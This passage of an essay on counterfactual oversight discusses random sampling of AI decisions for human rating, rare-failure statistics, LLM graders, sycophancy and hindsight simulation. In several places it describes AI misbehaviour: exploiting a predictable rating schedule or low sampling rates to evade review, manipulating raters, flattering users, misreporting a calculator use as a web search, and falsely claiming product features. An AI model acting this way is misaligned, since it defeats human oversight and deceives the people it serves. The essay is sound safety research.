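the rating $R$ of action $a$ in case $x$, given that someone rates it. Christiano points out that any useful predictor can answer conditional questions like this. A more capable one might not need a real rater at all, because it could predict what Bob would say if people had trained him to oversee the system. Christiano conservatively assumes that people have to run the experiment to get good predictions about it.

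How often ratings are needed depends on how well the predictor understands people. Someone who has heard a colleague say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that she would object to dropping them, without having seen her react to a dropped box. A weak predictor needs regular ratings, although many copies of a system can share them. Raters also need practice, since a person who steps in very rarely may have forgotten what to do. Christiano imagines one person carefully reviewing a few decisions a day for a warehouse of thousands of machines.

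### What the coin guarantees

If the coin is independent of the case and the action, then rated decisions are a fair sample of all decisions:

$$P(x,a\mid C=1)=P(x,a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E\left[\ell(x,a)\mid C=1\right]=\mathbb E\left[\ell(x,a)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is any measure of how bad a decision is. This holds however much the invoices have changed since spring. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the rated cases "really must behave well on test data", by which he means the cases it meets in use.

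The guarantee fails if the assistant can predict which invoices will be rated. Suppose the software rates every invoice whose log number ends in 00. An assistant that noticed this could handle those invoices perfectly, handle the other 99 percent any way at all, and still get excellent ratings. A cryptographically secure random-number generator would prevent this. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need one to choose their training cases, but he wants a solution that would still work for extremely capable systems.

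The guarantee also requires overlap, meaning that every decision must have some chance of being selected for rating. The accountants must also rate the action the assistant actually took, using an accurate record of the case. Even then, the guarantee covers only the ratings, and the forged purchase order would still be rated 9.

When opinions change, the predictor takes time to adjust. Suppose the finance director's ban takes effect on a Monday, five invoices a day list a new bank account, and the company rates one decision in 200. The first rating of such an invoice will arrive after about 40 days. Until then, the assistant makes the same mistake on rated and unrated invoices, so results for the two groups match, as guaranteed, but are bad for both. A predictor given the director's memo as input could adjust sooner. Christiano counts this as an advantage of predicting people's responses,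 since the predictions can change with the circumstances.

The random sample is useful even if the company doesn't train on it. Training on cases that resemble deployment helps the assistant perform well, but the company can train on anything that works, including old or artificial invoices. To know whether the assistant is safe to use, the company has to test it on cases drawn from deployment. An engineer can use the same rating for testing and training by comparing it with the prediction before adding it to the training data.

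The test measures average behaviour, because the equation sets one average equal to another. An assistant that makes one disastrous payment in ten million decisions has an excellent average, and the rated sample will probably look perfect.

### What 100 ratings a day can reveal

Christiano suggests 0.001 percent as an illustrative chance of heads. If about 3,300 companies of this size shared one assistant, it would make ten million decisions a day. About 100 of those decisions would come up heads and need a rating. At two minutes each, one person could rate them all in about three and a half hours.

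Rating 100 of 10 million decisions a day is enough to measure common problems. If raters would reject 5 percent of decisions, a month of 3,000 ratings measures that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. But the ratings will usually miss rare problems. A fault that occurs once in a million decisions happens ten times a day, and each occurrence has a one-in-100,000 chance of being rated, so raters will see an example about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years.

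Suppose all 36,500 ratings collected in a year are good. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of this is $(1-f)^{36{,}500}$, which drops to 5 percent when $f$ is about 0.0082 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the system could still be failing up to about 820 times a day.

Signing up more customers would not improve this figure, because the number of decisions would grow along with the number of ratings. If each decision has a chance $p$ of being rated, a record with no observed failures is compatible with up to about $3/p$ failures over the whole period, however many decisions there are. That is 300,000 failures at Christiano's rate and 600 at one rating in 200, which is between one and two a day over a year. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single ruinous payment, the company would have to rate 95 percent of its payments.

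A system that misbehaved on purpose could exploit these odds without predicting which payments would be rated. If it needed only one harmful payment to achieve its aim, there would be a 99.999 percent chance that nobody rated that payment.

### Harm that comes before the rating

Even a rating that catches a fault may come too late. At Christiano's rate, the assistant would repeat a fault 100,000 times on average before one of the cases was randomly selected for rating, and it would already have made that payment too. At one in 200, the average would be 200 times. This may be tolerable if the company can recover the money, but it probably can't if the payments went to a fraudster.

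Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to an assumption in nearly all learning theory that no single mistake does too much harm. A standard learning method can make any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per decision goes to zero. For example, a system that made $\sqrt T$ mistakes in $T$ decisions would make about 3,200 in its first ten million and 10,000 in its first hundred million, so its error rate would fall while the total damage grew. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* adds that standard methods often have regret proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the worst payment could cost €10 million instead of €1,000, the regret guarantee would become about 10,000 times weaker.

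Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of averaging them. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision $t$, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of all the $\mu_t$. Suppose each payment has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the company. The average is then 99.9999 percent, but at 3,000 payments a day, the company has only a 33 percent chance of surviving the year.

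Christiano treats catastrophic failures as a separate problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). One approach is to have a *red team* search for inputs that make the system fail, then train the system on what they find, over many rounds. He sees serious difficulties with this and doesn't think it can work alone, though he expects it to combine well with other techniques. For the invoice company, a red team could invent forged orders and new bank accounts before any criminal did, without any money leaving the company.

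But a red team that finds nothing may just have been unlucky. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the team as a process $D$ that produces inputs, and asking for

$$\mathbb P_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right],$$

the probability that the system $M$ does something catastrophic, which $C$ denotes here, on an input from that process. This probability can be above zero even if the team usually fails to find an example. A good estimate would warn the developers of failures too rare for sampling to turn up. It would still apply to the red team's inputs, and the invoices that arrive after deployment may be different.

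The company can also have someone approve the riskiest payments in advance, so it no longer relies on a prediction for those. This works only if the company can recognise which payments are risky.

### Raters who see one case in 200

A different difficulty is that people no longer see most cases once predicted instructions replace real ones. Yudkowsky (2015) raised this in an exchange with Christiano, though he accepted that a system that works well with real instructions should also work with accurate predictions of them if nothing else changes. Suppose a supplier splits a €50,000 bill into ten invoices of €5,000 to stay below the amount that needs a manager's signature. An accountant who processed all ten would probably notice. If the company rates one decision in 200, there is about a 5 percent chance that anyone rates at least one of these invoices, and about a 0.1 percent chance that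 anyone rates at least two.

Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose an accountant has a 1 percent chance, each time she reads an invoice from a certain supplier, of asking why its prices keep rising. Predicting that she says nothing is right 99 percent of the time. Over 300 invoices, a real accountant has a 95 percent chance of asking at least once, but a predicted accountant who always gives the most likely response never asks. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that after many silent rounds a person would become very likely to speak, so predicting silence would by then be a large and obvious error. He doubted that a predictor that captured only part of human behaviour would get this right. A simpler fix is to draw each predicted response at random according to its probability, so that the predicted accountant also asks about once in 100 invoices.

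Rare checks may also change how people rate. An accountant who gets one random check a month may suspect a problem with the invoice and mark it more harshly than usual, and the predictor would then learn to predict those harsher ratings. The effect should disappear when one team rates for thousands of companies, because checks arrive all day. It is harder to avoid when the rare event can't become routine, as when software erases an oracle's answer and people have to manage without it. The designers could make the erasure look like a more common event. If ordinary faults block 1 percent of answers and deliberate erasure blocks 0.001 percent, only about one missing answer in 1,000 is deliberate, so people will assume that each is an ordinary fault and follow their usual plan for faults.

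### Wei Dai's remaining problems

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists several problems that random selection doesn't solve. One is that a predictor built with current techniques might perform very badly, perhaps even malignly, while it adjusts to new conditions. The 40-day wait after the ban is a mild example of this.

Another risk is that a hostile person or AI might gain control of the ratings. Suppose the accountants take a month to rate each sampled payment, and the evidence available to the predictor suggests that a fraudster will break into the rating software within that month. The predictor's best prediction of the recorded rating is then whatever the fraudster would enter. Faster ratings would reduce this risk, but Christiano's scheme is attractive partly because raters can take their time.

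Dai gives a stranger version in which the predictor infers that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will at some point change its training signal, and gives the answers it predicts they will reward. He also worries that a predictor that can't model a person exactly will instead predict someone humanlike with different values. Both scenarios require a far more capable predictor than the invoice company's, and no experiment has shown either happening.

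The last item is *inner alignment*, the problem of getting training to produce a model that pursues the objective it was trained on. Here the objective is to predict well in the current episode, assuming that the software has selected that episode for training. A commenter described a learning algorithm that could go wrong because it scrambles the model's weights after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. A model keeps its weights for long only if it succeeds many times in a row, so the algorithm favours models that use one episode to make later ones easier. For example, an assistant might spend October making the accountants more lenient in November.

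The commenter later accepted that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to do better on the current episode and so discourages sacrificing that episode for later ones. Another participant still found long-range planning plausible, because a model that acts in the real world can affect its future episodes and may not treat the end of an episode as a boundary. Random ratings would help settle the question only if the resulting misbehaviour were common enough to appear in the sample.

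### Asking when unsure

With a random draw, the accountants spend most of their rating time on routine invoices that the assistant already handles well. The company might get more from the same 15 ratings a day if the assistant asked for ratings on the cases it found difficult. The assistant would need a way to recognise those cases.

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested three ways to detect when network conditions differ from those in training. They used Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. Pensieve beats a simple rule when the network resembles its training data and typically does worse than the rule when it doesn't. The first detector learned what recent network speeds looked like in training and flagged unusual ones. The second measured how much five copies of the controller,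 differing only in their starting weights, disagreed about what to do. The third measured disagreement among five estimates of how well the controller would perform. After repeated warnings, the system switched to the simple rule.

Preliminary results suggested that such a system can keep Pensieve's advantage on familiar networks without its losses on unfamiliar ones, but the results depended heavily on the choice of detector. Someone also has to set the threshold. If it is too low, the system abandons a good policy because of noise, and if it is too high, the system keeps a bad one. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent of the simple rule would be to hold the payment and ask.

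Not all uncertainty is worth a question. Suppose the predictor gives a 50 percent chance of approval to two kinds of invoice. The accountants have rated thousands of the first kind and split evenly, because half of them like early payment and half don't. Nobody has rated the second kind, and the predictor thinks it equally likely that the accountants would approve all of them or none. The expected information from one more rating is

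$$H\left(\mathbb E_\theta\left[p_\theta\right]\right)-\mathbb E_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the predictor's hypotheses, $p_\theta$ is the approval rate under each, and $H$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. For the invoices that divide the accountants, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so asking teaches the predictor nothing. For the unrated kind it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a single answer settles the question. A neural network that reports only "50 percent" doesn't distinguish the two, which is why engineers often use disagreement between several networks as a substitute.

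### An imitator that asks less and less

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved that a system can ask ever more rarely and still be safe, under strong assumptions. Their system imitates a person, the *demonstrator*, instead of predicting her ratings. It starts with a list of possible models of how she chooses, updates their probabilities whenever she acts, and takes seriously every model that is likely enough compared with the models above it. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how likely that is. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and it asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over:

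$$\pi(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi'(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\pi(a).$$

Suppose one serious model of the accountant gives a 90 percent chance of paying an invoice and a 10 percent chance of holding it, while another gives 60 and 40 percent. The imitator acts alone only to the extent that all the serious models agree, so it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, which is 0.6 for paying and 0.1 for holding. It asks with the remaining probability of 0.3.

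If $w$ is the prior probability of the true model, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the chance of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking. For example, a chance of $1/\sqrt t$ satisfies a bound of this form and leads to about 6,300 questions in the first ten million decisions. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model always remains among the serious ones. When it does, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem covers the imitator's whole history, including any early mistakes, in a world that never resets.

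The theorem requires the true demonstrator to be on the list at the start. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person never matches her exactly. Someone also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, whose value nobody knows. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The theorem's bound is too loose to use for planning. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency with three fussy clients, using about half a million models of the agent who picks their restaurants. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 questions on average, and no client quit. That is about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. With equal prior weight on every model, the bound for the same example is about $2\times10^{50}$. The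 theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but the toy example is the only evidence of how soon.

Plaut and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. In general, a system that asks a *mentor* for help on a vanishing share of decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Their positive result needs the mentor's fixed policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also needs *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor took in a similar case is nearly as safe in this one:

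$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in case $x$, and the constant $L$ limits how fast the risk can rise with the distance between two cases. Under these conditions, the share of decisions on which the system asks and the total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero as the planned number of decisions $T$ grows.

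*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm if the current situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. The paper points out that total regret shrinks with the length of the planned run, not as time passes within a run, so an assistant is not free of risk after a good first year.

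### Why confident mistakes escape

Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano gave an example with ten barrels that a person can look inside and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The mistake seems absurd to the person, but the prediction was sensible given the AI's data.

A system that asks only when unsure would not have asked about the tenth barrel or the twelve-day-old bank account. Five predictors trained on the spring ratings would all give the payment a 9, so a disagreement test would find no disagreement, the expected information from a question would be zero, and the assistant would pay. Because it learns only from the questions it asks, it would go on paying. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by assumption. The models their system takes seriously would have to include one of an accountant who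 obeys the ban, and that model's disagreement would prompt a question. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor whose policy never changes, which rules out the ban.

Random checks happen whether or not the assistant is uncertain. Suppose the company uses ten of its 15 daily ratings to answer the assistant's questions and five to check decisions drawn at random, so that every decision has at least a one-in-600 chance of being rated. With five new-account invoices a day, an accountant will rate one about every 120 days. That is slow, but if the company relied only on the assistant's questions, an accountant might never rate one. After the first unexpected rating of 2, the predictors' estimates for new accounts may start to differ, and the assistant will then ask about the next few.

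The assistant asks mostly about difficult cases, so the company can't simply average all 15 ratings. The company can instead use only the five ratings collected at random, or weight each of the 15 by one over its chance of selection.

### Tests built from real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI now uses samples of real use to test models before release. Engineers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They then measure how often the new answers show known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. After release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

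Unlike counterfactual oversight, this method collects ratings before the new model is deployed, so a bad answer harms nobody. The sample comes from the previous model's users, who may ask for different things once the new model arrives. OpenAI describes the method as a way to find risks and guide release decisions, not as a source of ratings for training.

The sample also leaves many people out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from programs that call the model directly. Messages from a company's invoice assistant that calls OpenAI's models directly could therefore not have been selected.

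For the conversations it does include, the method comes close to meeting Christiano's condition that the system can't tell which cases people will check. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It recognised 98.9 to 100 percent of examples from traditional tests.

Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. Across the releases studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than guessing that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The largest error was for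 "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. This matters for systems that take actions, because engineers can't test an unreleased model on live accounts. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitator also had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, which is close to chance.

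Like Christiano's coin, the method is unlikely to catch rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, so the company still relies on red teams and targeted tests for such rare failures.

Outside researchers usually can't make such checks because, as OpenAI notes, laboratories generally can't share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from this data were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

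All the labels in the main study came from GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the last answer in each conversation using a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The same graders produced the forecasts and the figures used to check them after release. A forecast could therefore match the later figures exactly even if the graders missed the same fault both times.

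## Stand-ins for the missing human rating

In OpenAI's tests on real conversations, a language model did all the grading. The invoice company could also use a model as a grader, or count the reactions of the people who deal with the assistant every day. Either would produce scores for autumn decisions without taking up an accountant's time. But the scores would come from a new rating process, with its own raters, selection of cases and blind spots.

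### Feedback from users

Suppose the company puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the replies that the assistant sends to suppliers. A click records the supplier's judgement, and a supplier promised same-day payment will be pleased whatever the promise costs the company. The clicks also cover only the replies that suppliers chose to rate. If one in 10 dissatisfied suppliers clicks thumbs-down and one in 50 satisfied suppliers clicks thumbs-up, then 64 percent of clicks are positive when 90 percent of suppliers are satisfied. When satisfaction falls to 80 percent, the positive share also falls, to 44 percent, but the company can't convert that share into a satisfaction rate unless it knows how often each group clicks.

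In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.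 OpenAI also thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small example shows how a new signal can do this without changing the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, flattery wins when $0.4w>0.2(1-w)$, which means when $w$ is above one third. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

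Before release, the updated model did generally well on the usual test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward.

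The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the fuller account, it added that it would make sycophancy tests part of its release process and block a launch over sycophancy even if the A/B results looked good.

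The episode shows that a company can collect plenty of approval after deployment and still misjudge its model. Because several things changed together, it's unclear from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, and it notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Clicks therefore seem safer for detecting problems than for training, especially since training on them can reward a model for manipulating the users who click.

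### AI graders

An AI grader, often called an *LLM-as-a-judge*, can score all 3,000 of the company's daily decisions at little cost. The way developers build the grader determines whose judgement its scores reflect. Some graders imitate human raters. Others apply written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a method by Bai and colleagues that trains a reward model on a language model's feedback on answers. Scores based on written principles reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them, as the model interprets the principles.

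A grader that the company trained on its spring ratings would itself be an approval predictor, and it would still give a 9 for paying the twelve-day-old bank account. The company could use it to add a million new scores, which would make the database look a hundred times larger, but every score would still derive from the same 10,000 ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that graders trained on human evaluations also inherit their biases and inconsistencies.

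A grader that applies written rules does better with the finance director's ban. Given her memo, it could reject the payment on the first day without any rated examples. However, the memo doesn't cover an old account whose number changed because two banks merged. The grader has to infer what the director would want, and nobody checks that inference unless someone rates the decision. It also can check only the record, so a perfect forgery satisfies a rule that every invoice must match an order.

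*Testing the Testers* (2025) cites an early result in which GPT-4, used as a grader, agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer graders on MT-Bench, one of the collections behind that result. When human experts preferred one of two answers, the graders chose the same one 79 to 85 percent of the time.

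They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench it was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement is one in three, as they assume. Their percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa figures apparently include them. A kappa of 0.51 would then mean about 67 percent agreement over all comparisons, and much of the disagreement would be over answers that people thought equally good.

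Agreement also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The grader based on Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A company that checked its grader only on letters to suppliers would therefore know little about how well it judged payments.

A grader's consistency is a poor substitute for its agreement with human ratings. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.99. But it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Position had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. None of the 21 graders showed much preference for longer answers, once a common complaint. However, Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions and switched off reasoning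 in models that normally reason first.

An engineer can cancel an AI grader's preference for position by showing it each pair of answers in both orders, but neither this nor averaging several graders' ratings removes a bias that all the graders share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI graders' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same behaviour didn't. The AI graders' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

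Written criteria don't remove favouritism either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Pombal and colleagues that graders working from a rubric prefer answers by models from their own family. If the assistant and its grader came from the same developer, a high score could partly reflect that favouritism. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that graders with similar overall agreement with people may still have different preferences, which a single agreement figure can hide.

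An AI grader is more trustworthy when accountants also rate a small random sample. Let $g_i$ be its verdict (1 or 0) on each of $N$ decisions, and $R_j$ the accountants' verdict on $n$ of them. The company can estimate the accountants' approval rate by

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j-g_j).$$

The second term corrects the grader's average for its average error on the sample. Suppose the accountants would approve 90 percent of decisions and the grader agrees with them on 95 percent. A month's 450 human ratings alone measure approval to within 2.8 percentage points. Adding the grader reduces the margin to about 2.1 points, as if the accountants had rated 1.8 times as many decisions. If the grader gets worse after a rule change, the correction grows. The second term can't be calculated without human ratings.

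### Ratings given before the outcome

Someone who rates a decision before its outcome is known has to forecast that outcome. Suppose the company must pay for some goods in advance, and an accountant would give the payment a 9 if the goods arrive and a 1 if they don't. If she thinks delivery is 90 percent likely, her expected score is 8.2. A reassuring note from the assistant could raise her estimate to 99 percent and her score to 8.9. If the true chance is 70 percent, the average score she would give after the fact is 6.6 with or without the note. In symbols, her two ratings are

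$$\sum_o P_{\text{rater}}(o)\,U(o)\qquad\text{and, on average,}\qquad \sum_o P_{\text{true}}(o)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ is an outcome and $U(o)$ the score she would give it. Training on the first rewards the assistant for changing $P_{\text{rater}}$, which is often easier than finding a better supplier.

The company could wait for the outcome before asking for ratings, but outcomes may take months and some are harmful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation. After the user talks to the AI and makes a decision, a *world model* predicts the consequences, and the rater takes them into account. The developers can leave the AI's claims to the user out of the world model's input, so the AI doesn't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

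They tested this on chatbots that helped customers choose a restaurant, an online course, or a product in an online shop. The chatbot saw the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. The true utility was −1 if the customer bought an option without the feature they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied 10,000 comparisons in each setting as training feedback.

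In the shop, a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. It falsely told customers that products had certain features. When the simulated customers learned something about the outcome before giving feedback (hindsight), satisfaction was only 0.41 but true utility was 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility. The world model didn't have to be especially good, since true utility in the shop was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

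Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try a Llama-3-8B shop chatbot, half using one version and half using another. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given.

| Chatbot trained with | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regretted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
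| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally before the outcome. A shop that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to replace the chatbot that misled its customers.

The study is good evidence about how people rated the finished chatbots, but people supplied none of the feedback that trained them. To justify using Llama as a stand-in, the researchers compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and Llama matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a stand-in that matched the majority only 74 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of matching all ten.

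Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no complaint, because partial hindsight showed only how the chosen option turned out. Bail decisions also lack evidence about the options not chosen.

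The simulation also has to run long enough. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, and rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is about 1.1 times the range of a single step's reward after 20 steps, and about 0.05 times that range after 50. This assumes the simulated steps are accurate. In the shop, the important facts were in a table, but for a forged order they are missing from the record. A world model that treated the order as genuine would simulate the goods arriving, and the accountant would give the payment a 9. Training could also steer the assistant towards choices whose outcomes the world model predicts too favourably, as can happen with any learned grader.

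### Comparing predictions with long deliberation

Christiano suggests a direct test of whether predicted approval is good enough to replace a person's verdict. He thinks a fairly weak predictor might do better than a human who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. To find out, someone records the context of a decision and later has people consider it at length. If the AI predicts their conclusion better than the hurried human did, he says, the objection to letting it decide becomes "substantially weaker".

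For the invoice company, this means saving everything available at the time of a decision, then getting a prediction $\hat r$ from the assistant and a two-minute verdict $R_{\text{fast}}$ from an accountant. Colleagues who have seen neither spend an afternoon on the case, with a telephone, and agree on $R_{\text{slow}}$. The company compares

$$\mathbb E\left[(\hat r-R_{\text{slow}})^2\right]\qquad\text{with}\qquad\mathbb E\left[(R_{\text{fast}}-R_{\text{slow}})^2\right].$$

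The test takes a lot of work. Suppose the verdicts are yes or no, the assistant matches the slow verdict in 90 percent of cases, the hurried accountant matches it in 85 percent, and their mistakes are independent. The company then needs about 680 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At four hours per case, that is about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work for one person.

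An earlier project shows some of the practical difficulties. In his slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans describes an agent that, much like Arthur, takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgement. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict slow judgements from quick ones, which are easier to collect. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, first within seconds and then after more time. They had about four minutes in total for each statement that required a rough numerical estimate, and eight minutes to research each politician's statement online.

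The algorithms learned from a mixture of quick and slow answers, then predicted slow answers they hadn't seen. Always predicting "50 percent" gave a mean squared error of about 0.14 on both tasks. The best algorithm reduced this to 0.098 for the estimates but only to 0.123 for the political statements. Knowing the right answer is not enough to predict what people will conclude, because they often remain unsure. A hypothetical predictor that always predicted full confidence in the right answer did much worse, with errors of 0.216 for the estimates and 0.242 for the political statements.

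Evans and colleagues judged their dataset poorly suited to testing. The slow answers were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The dataset also had too few questions for the language models of the time to learn from the wording. A company repeating the exercise would need to use decisions that people judge differently after an afternoon's work.

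Deliberation can change what people think about public questions. *Deliberative polls* survey a representative group before and after its members study and discuss an issue, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether AI agents could simulate this process. It built agents from the survey records of real people and compared them with a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57 to 59 percent. The four simulated panels started with between 29 and 70 percent support, and after three rounds of debate all four had majorities against. Debate didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each agent reason alone. Simulated deliberation is therefore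 a poor standard for judging predictions about real deliberation.

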